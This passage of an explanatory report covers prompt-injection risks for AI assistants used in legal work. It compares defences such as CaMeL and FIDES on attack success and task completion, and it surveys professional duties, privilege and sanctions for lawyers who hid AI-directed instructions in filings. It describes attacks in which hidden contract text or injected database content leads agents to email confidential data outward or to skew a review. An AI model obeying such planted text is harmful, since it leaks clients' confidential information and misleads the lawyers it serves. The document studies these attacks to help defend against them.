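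A false summary becomes more dangerous if the plan depends on it. The lawyer might ask the assistant to send the NDA for signature if the changes are minor, and otherwise to display them. The program allows both outcomes, so the supplier's text only has to make the changes look minor. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee. A firm can prevent it by forbidding plans in which the decision to sign depends on the content of a counterparty's document.

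The same study shows how the protection can fail when several agents work together. The researchers built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

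The coordinating agent put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the injected instruction as trusted text and added the email. An assistant that passes its contract summary to a separate email agent could fail the same way.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and data between agents separately, with the tags intact. They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, but 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

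CaMeL also treats the user's request and the descriptions of tools as trusted. If a developer treated skills as trusted too, a malicious skill could add its own steps to the plan. Only a rule about who may read the files, or a person who reviews approval requests carefully, could then stop those steps. PromptArmor's demonstrations against Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork both used malicious skills.

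### Labels that travel with the data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, applies similar protection without fixing the whole plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label with two parts. Integrity records whether the data is trusted, and confidentiality records who may read it. When the assistant produces something from *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter combination of their labels:

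integrity(*x*, *y*) = trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The symbol ∩ means the people who appear on both lists. In the NDA example, the labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing memo | Trusted | Buyer's lawyer, finance director |
| Returned NDA | Untrusted | Buyer's lawyer, finance director, supplier's lawyer |
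| Any text based on both | Untrusted | Buyer's lawyer, finance director |

FIDES allows an outgoing message if the assistant decided to send it in a trusted context or if every recipient may read the contents, according to Kolluri and colleagues, who built on FIDES. If the hidden passage causes the assistant to email the memo to the supplier's lawyer, the message meets neither condition. The assistant can send a summary to the finance director even after reading the NDA, because the director may read the contents. The lawyer using the assistant can still disclose the memo on purpose, because the lawyer's instructions are trusted.

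The planning model in FIDES works one step at a time. The software hides untrusted data in variables, which the model can pass to tools without reading. If the model needs to know what a variable contains, it can ask a quarantined model a narrow question or open the variable itself. Opening it makes the context untrusted and restricts what the assistant may do afterwards. FIDES can therefore handle requests such as "do what the closing checklist requires", for which CaMeL can't write the program in advance. But each consequential step may then need the lawyer's approval.

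Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its policies were on, but practical attacks got through when the policies were off. With the policies on, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner when both used OpenAI's o1 model.

### The cost in usefulness

Developers of rival designs have tested CaMeL on ordinary tasks as well as attacks, and the losses are large.

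| Test | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Slack tasks with policies | None | 4 to 6 of 21 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Slack tasks without policies | None | 13 to 17 of 21 |

*SecureClaw* (2026) proposes a competing defence, which completed 59 of the same 97 tasks. The comparison ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) used four recent models, and its results suggest that the policies reduce task completion more than separating planning from reading does.

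Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how the separation alone affects task completion on a different set of professional tasks. Without any policies, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models may therefore reduce this loss, since they are better at planning work they can't see.

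Newer designs also recover some of the loss. Zhou and colleagues built a system called ELBA, in which the model writes programs that must pass an automatic type check before they run. The types describe which effects a program may have, such as writing to a file. ELBA lets the model read data and then write more code under the same restrictions. With policies on, it completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks.

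The injections in the Slack tests never succeeded, even without policies, so those tests showed little about security. The researchers therefore modified ELBA so that any part of the agent that read an injection would obey it. Between 16% and 42% of the injections then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This test matters most for a deceived assistant because it measures the protection that remains once the model has failed. However, ELBA completed only 40–48% of the users' tasks in that test.

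Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons make enforced policies look worse than they are. An agent with policies fails a task whenever a policy blocks an action, even if a person would have approved it. The unprotected agent acts freely, although many real products would ask for approval first. The researchers instead counted the tasks that agents could finish without approval, assuming that an unprotected agent must ask before every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the unprotected agent finished 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, 59.1%.

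For a law firm that already requires approval of every outgoing email, labels could therefore reduce the number of approval requests. PRUDENTIA gives the planning model the policies so that it can choose steps that comply. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks overall.

PRUDENTIA avoids some of these approvals by letting the user endorse a document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten separate actions. This would be risky with a counterparty's contract. The lawyer would endorse the contract based on its visible text, but the endorsement would also make the model trust any white text hidden between the clauses.

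None of these tests involved contract review. A review that ends with a list on the lawyer's screen needs few consequential actions, so policies might interfere with it less than with the office tasks in the benchmarks. They would probably interfere more with a closing, which involves many emails and signature requests.

### Wrong labels and policies that are hard to write

An enforced rule works only if text is labelled correctly. Suppose a firm's software files a signed supplier agreement in the precedent bank and labels everything there as the firm's own work. The supplier's clauses would then count as trusted, and so would any instructions in them. A contract that both sides have edited is also hard to label, because one label has to cover text from two authors.

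Treating the whole file as untrusted is the safe choice, but it would make most of a matter folder untrusted, along with nearly everything the assistant writes from those files. The assistant would often ask the lawyer to approve harmless actions, and the lawyer might start approving them without reading the requests. Labeling each passage would be more precise, but the software would need to know who wrote each one. Tracked changes provide some of this information, although a counterparty can edit a document with tracking off.

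Policies raise a similar problem. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a successor to these designs, notes that detailed policies can express more than simple labels, but the guarantee then holds only if each tool's policy is correct and complete. A firm that adds a connector for a new data room must decide what the assistant may send there, and one careless rule could undo the protection. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can manage this and hopes for well-chosen defaults.

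Law firms have an advantage over most users because they already keep many of the records that such rules require. Their document systems and ethical walls record who may and may not open each matter. Software could use these records to set the permitted readers for every file, so nobody would have to write a policy for the pricing memo. But the records cover only people inside the firm. To decide what a counterparty may receive, the firm would also need a record of what it has already sent them and what the client has agreed to disclose.

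## Consequences for law firms and for those who plant instructions

Suppose an outside law firm reviews the NDA for the buyer, and its assistant sends the pricing memo to the supplier's lawyer. The firm has to work out whether it broke its duty of confidentiality, whom it must tell, and whether the memo keeps any legal protection. As of early December 2026, no court or disciplinary body appears to have answered these questions for a leak caused by prompt injection, so lawyers have to reason from rules written for hacking, lost laptops and misdirected emails.

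### Whether the firm took enough care

Rule 1.6(c) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized disclosure of client information. A leak doesn't breach the rule if the lawyer made such efforts. The official comment lists factors for judging whether efforts were reasonable: how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak would be without further safeguards, what those safeguards would cost, how hard they are to set up, and how much they would hinder the lawyer's work.

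A firm that let the assistant search the whole matter folder and send email without approval would do badly on this test, because the memo was very sensitive and reviewing the NDA in a separate session would have taken little effort. A firm breached through a vulnerability like EchoLeak, which no customer setting could have stopped, would have a much better defence. A firm that ignored a vendor's warning, such as Anthropic's advice about its Outlook add-in and privileged mailboxes, would have to explain why.

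The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the Model Rules to generative AI. Before lawyers put client information into a tool, they must evaluate the risk that others will gain access to that information. The opinion focuses mainly on tools that learn from what users enter. It requires the client's informed consent for these tools, and standard wording in an engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion doesn't discuss hostile documents, but the duty to evaluate the risk of disclosure is broad enough to cover them.

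The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) addresses assistants that act on their own. It tells lawyers not to let such systems send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review, though it never uses the term "prompt injection". It also warns of disclosure across matters, and says that relying on a vendor's general marketing assurances is not a reasonable effort. The guidance interprets existing duties, as does the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules*.

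Daniel Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of the bar in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, gives advice on prompt injection in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. He recommends pasting an opponent's PDF into a plain-text editor before any AI reads it. He also suggests telling the assistant to treat the document only as material to analyse. He calls this simple but effective, although attackers who adapt can often get past such a warning.

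Bush and Gray argue that a US lawyer who fails to screen incoming documents or verify important AI output may also breach the duties of competence and supervision.

### Telling clients and regulators

Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 483, from 2018, a firm must make reasonable efforts to detect a data breach, stop it and find out what happened. If it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has obtained a current client's material confidential information, it must tell the client enough to decide what to do next. In the NDA example, the buyer needs to know before the next round of bargaining, because the supplier now knows the buyer's highest price.

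The opinion found no duty in the Model Rules to notify former clients, although other laws or a contract may require it. This gap matters when an assistant searches old files, because it may leak a document from a matter that closed years ago.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties when a leak includes information about identifiable people (personal data). A price limit isn't personal data, but the memo may also name employees or discuss their pay.

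| Source of the duty | Trigger | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 483 | Known or suspected loss of a client's material information | The current client | No fixed number of days |
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The data protection authority | Where feasible, 72 hours after the firm becomes aware |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A high risk to the people concerned | Those people | Without undue delay |

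In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting reports to authorities to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities allow a firm to treat a breach as less serious if the data reached someone it can trust to return it. An email sent to the wrong law firm by accident might qualify, but not if the recipient's side had planted the instruction that caused it. A firm that mistakes the attack for an accident could underestimate the risk and fail to report the breach.

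The 72 hours start when the firm is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. Reaching that certainty could take months if the email looks normal in the activity log.

### Whether the leak waives privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence if their purpose was legal advice. It covers less than the duty of confidentiality. If the finance director wrote the pricing memo for purely commercial reasons, it was probably never privileged. A lawyer's memo on how much liability the buyer could safely accept would be privileged, but if the assistant had sent that to the supplier instead, the supplier might argue in a later lawsuit that the buyer had lost the privilege by disclosing it.

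Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), an inadvertent disclosure doesn't waive privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct the error. But the rule covers only disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency, so it wouldn't govern a leak during a private negotiation. It could apply if hostile text in an opponent's documents caused a law firm's assistant to add a privileged memo to the files the firm was producing in a federal lawsuit. No court appears to have applied the rule to a disclosure caused by prompt injection.

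The firm would have a good argument that such a disclosure was inadvertent, because nobody on its side meant to disclose the memo. The opponent could reply that the firm chose to let the assistant send documents, or that a lawyer clicked "approve". But a firm that lets the assistant send documents in general has not decided to disclose the memo, and a lawyer who approves a message without opening the attachment makes much the same mistake as one who attaches the wrong file.

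The dispute would probably be mostly about whether the firm took reasonable precautions. The official note to the rule says that using advanced software to screen for privileged material may count as a reasonable step, depending on the circumstances. The firm could cite limits on access, required approvals and a model with a low attack success rate. Its opponent could cite the vendor's warnings and any connector the firm had enabled but didn't need.

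The note doesn't require a party to recheck everything it has produced, but the party must respond to obvious signs of a mistake. Once the firm finds the memo in the log, it should demand the memo's return at once. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that receives such a demand in litigation must return, set aside or destroy the document, and may not use it until the court has decided the privilege claim.

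When Rule 502(b) doesn't apply, the result depends on state waiver law or, for some claims, on federal common law. The note describes three approaches courts took before the rule. A few courts found a waiver only if the disclosure was intentional, which would protect the buyer. A few treated any disclosure as a waiver, and most asked whether the holder had been careless.

The buyer could also argue that the supplier stole the memo, since theft normally doesn't end the owner's privilege, but a court may still consider the owner's precautions. In *Suburban Sew 'N Sweep v. Swiss-Bernina* (1981), a federal court in Illinois refused to protect a company's draft letters to its lawyer, which its opponents had taken from its rubbish, because the company could have destroyed them first. A buyer whose firm had set up its assistant carelessly could face a similar argument.

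In federal litigation, a judge can order in advance that disclosures connected with the case do not waive privilege. The parties to a negotiation can agree on something similar, but the agreement binds only them, and in the example they have not yet signed the NDA. Successfully arguing that privilege was not waived would keep the memo out of evidence, but the supplier would still know its contents.

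### *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*

Courts have already punished people for planting instructions, but only when the instructions were in court papers. Matthew Elliott, the Connecticut litigant whose white text was described earlier, was suing a medical company without a lawyer. Elliott's hidden text told any AI model to agree with the motion and treat a clerk's earlier refusal as an error. Judge Walter Spader ordered Elliott to explain and warned against concealing text. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), which quotes the ruling at length, reports that Elliott then hid more messages, including one in a document filed on the morning of the hearing.

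Elliott described the first instructions as an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages as a joke. In an email quoted in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026), Elliott argued that the instruction could do little harm, because either no AI would read it or it would reveal that the court was using one. A harmless phrase would have been enough to test for an AI reader, but Elliott's text asked for a result in Elliott's favour. Spader did not find the explanation credible.

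Spader used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian ruling for this decision and a Westlaw tool to check legal authorities, but no AI reviews the court's filings. He punished the hidden text anyway, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt". A filing is addressed to both the court and the opposing party, but Elliott had added a message that the opposing party could neither see nor answer. Spader compared this to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the judge privately.

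Connecticut had adopted a rule on AI in court filings only weeks earlier. It requires people to verify an AI tool's output but doesn't mention text planted to mislead someone else's tool. Spader relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper, but he did not impose a fine or dismiss the case. Spader might have been more lenient about a single attempt. *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* (Kumar and Kumar, 2026) quotes him as saying that repeating the conduct after a warning called for a firmer response.

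This is an unpublished decision by a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

### The Brazilian cases

On May 12, 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers 10% of the R$842,500 in dispute, or about US$16,000, and reported them to the bar. Their white text in an employee's claim told any AI to contest the claim superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Defendants contest claims, so the text seems to have been aimed at the opposing lawyer's assistant at least as much as at the court's. The case therefore resembles a hostile contract more closely than Elliott's does.

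The defendant never filed an answer, so there was none for the instruction to distort. The court held that the lawyers committed the offence by filing the document, whatever the result. Brazil's code of civil procedure normally leaves punishing lawyers to the bar, but according to Sagin, the court reasoned that lawyers lose this protection when they act as saboteurs. Sagin finds the reasoning sound, though a higher court could read the exemption more broadly.

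Accounts differ on whether software or the judge found the text. Zeller writes in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* that Galileu, an AI system used in Brazil's labour courts, identified it during the judge's review. He also cites a report by the news outlet G1 that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. Sagin credits the judge, and says that Brazilian courts protect themselves mainly through human review, not automatic filters. The case is therefore uncertain evidence that automated screening works.

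Brazilian authorities have acted in other cases too. In June an appeal judge in Paraíba refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 against a lawyer (PB Agora, *Caso inédito*, 2026). The same month, the Rondônia bar provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for hidden commands (Rondônia Dinâmica, *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). Brazil's Supreme Court had its first case in September. The lawyer admitted hiding the commands and blamed "anguish", and Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes (Macia, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, 2026). The fine was R$5,000 (Pontes, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, 2026).

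### What carries over to stolen data

Elliott and the Parauapebas lawyers wanted to influence a reader and did not try to obtain a document. In *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, Lee and Wood (2026) consider both cases less dangerous than the false login page in Vincent AI, because the harm depends on what the reader's software can do.

If a hidden instruction is wrong even when no AI reads it, as the courts reasoned, one written to steal a client's memo is surely at least as wrong. But both courts relied on their power over documents filed with them. No judge supervises the negotiation of an NDA, so the buyer would need a statute, a civil claim or a complaint to the bar.

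### The liability of a counterparty who plants a data-stealing clause

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied any of the laws in this table to an instruction planted in a contract.

| Law | What is settled | What is argued |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information is a crime | Whether the supplier "accesses" a computer when the buyer's own assistant opens the file |
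| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access known to be unauthorized is an offence | Whether the author of a contract passage causes what the assistant does |
| US wire fraud statute | Confidential business information can be property, and the scheme need not succeed | Whether a statement that deceives only software is a false pretence |
| US trade secret law | Misrepresentation is an improper way to obtain a secret | Whether prompt injection counts as misrepresentation |
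| Professional conduct rules | Lawyers may not engage in deceit, even outside court | How far the rules reach a clause in plain view |

The supplier's main defence under the US computer crime statute is that only the assistant entered the buyer's system, and it had permission. The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) helps this defence, because its test is whether the relevant part of a computer was open or closed to the person using it. The prosecution could answer that the memo was closed to the supplier, and that federal law also punishes people who commit a crime through an innocent intermediary.

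An older case, *United States v. Morris* (1991), supports the prosecution. An appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose worm broke into computers without further action by him. But the worm exploited flaws in programs and guessed passwords, whereas a contract contains only words that the buyer asked its assistant to read.

The British offence seems to fit more easily, because it doesn't require the offender to use the computer personally or to obtain anything. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a false representation can also be made to a system designed to respond to communications, with or without human involvement, which answers the objection that nobody can lie to a machine. The prosecution would still have to prove dishonesty and an intent to gain money or other property, or to cause someone else to lose it. A supplier that wanted the memo so it could charge a higher price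 would probably have that intent.

Bush and Gray think US courts would probably treat prompt injection as an improper way to obtain a trade secret, but note that no court has definitively decided this. They discuss attacks that extract an AI system's own confidential instructions, and their argument about deception applies equally to a pricing memo. The owner of a trade secret must have taken reasonable measures to protect it, so a court would examine the buyer's security here too.

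A lawyer who hid a document-stealing instruction in a contract would have little defence against a charge of deceit under Model Rule 8.4(c). The rule doesn't bind the supplier's businesspeople. If one of them planted the text without the lawyer's knowledge and the lawyer then received the memo, the lawyer would still have a duty under Model Rule 4.4(b), which requires lawyers to notify the sender promptly if they know, or reasonably should know, that a document was sent inadvertently.

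Finding a payload in the supplier's file doesn't prove that the supplier planted it. Several people may have edited the file, or the supplier may have unknowingly passed on text that had copied itself from another document, as in Måløy's Word attack.

### The hard case of a visible clause

Spader wrote that Elliott could have addressed the court's or an opponent's AI in plain, visible words. A contract clause in ordinary black type that addresses AI reviewers seems to meet this condition. The drafter can argue that the buyer's lawyer was free to read the clause and strike it out, and that people who sign contracts are generally bound by terms they did not read.

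But Spader's reason was that everyone could see visible words and answer them. An assistant may act on a clause before any lawyer reads it, and a drafter who expects this gets much of the benefit of hiding the clause.

If a clause tells AI reviewers to record that there are no service-level commitments, but a schedule contains some, the clause makes a false statement about the contract. The buyer would still find it difficult to claim misrepresentation, because it usually has to show that it was justified in relying on the statement, and it could have read the schedule. It might blame its own lawyer instead. Statements of opinion are even harder to challenge. Under the official comment to Model Rule 4.1, negotiators' estimates of price or value are ordinarily not statements of fact, and a supplier might argue the same about describing its liability cap as "market standard".

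A visible clause stating that the buyer's software will send pricing documents to the supplier's lawyer raises the question of consent. The buyer hasn't agreed to anything when the assistant reads the clause in a draft NDA, though the supplier could describe it as an ordinary disclosure term. If the assistant acted after the buyer had signed, the supplier's position would be much stronger, and the dispute might be about an unwise contract term instead of a theft.

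The buyer would also have to prove intent. Spader treated the concealment as evidence of Elliott's malicious purpose, but a visible clause lacks that evidence. The supplier could say that it wrote the clause for the buyer's staff, much as the EchoLeak email appeared to address employees. It would have more trouble explaining records showing that it had tested the clause on its own copy of the buyer's assistant.
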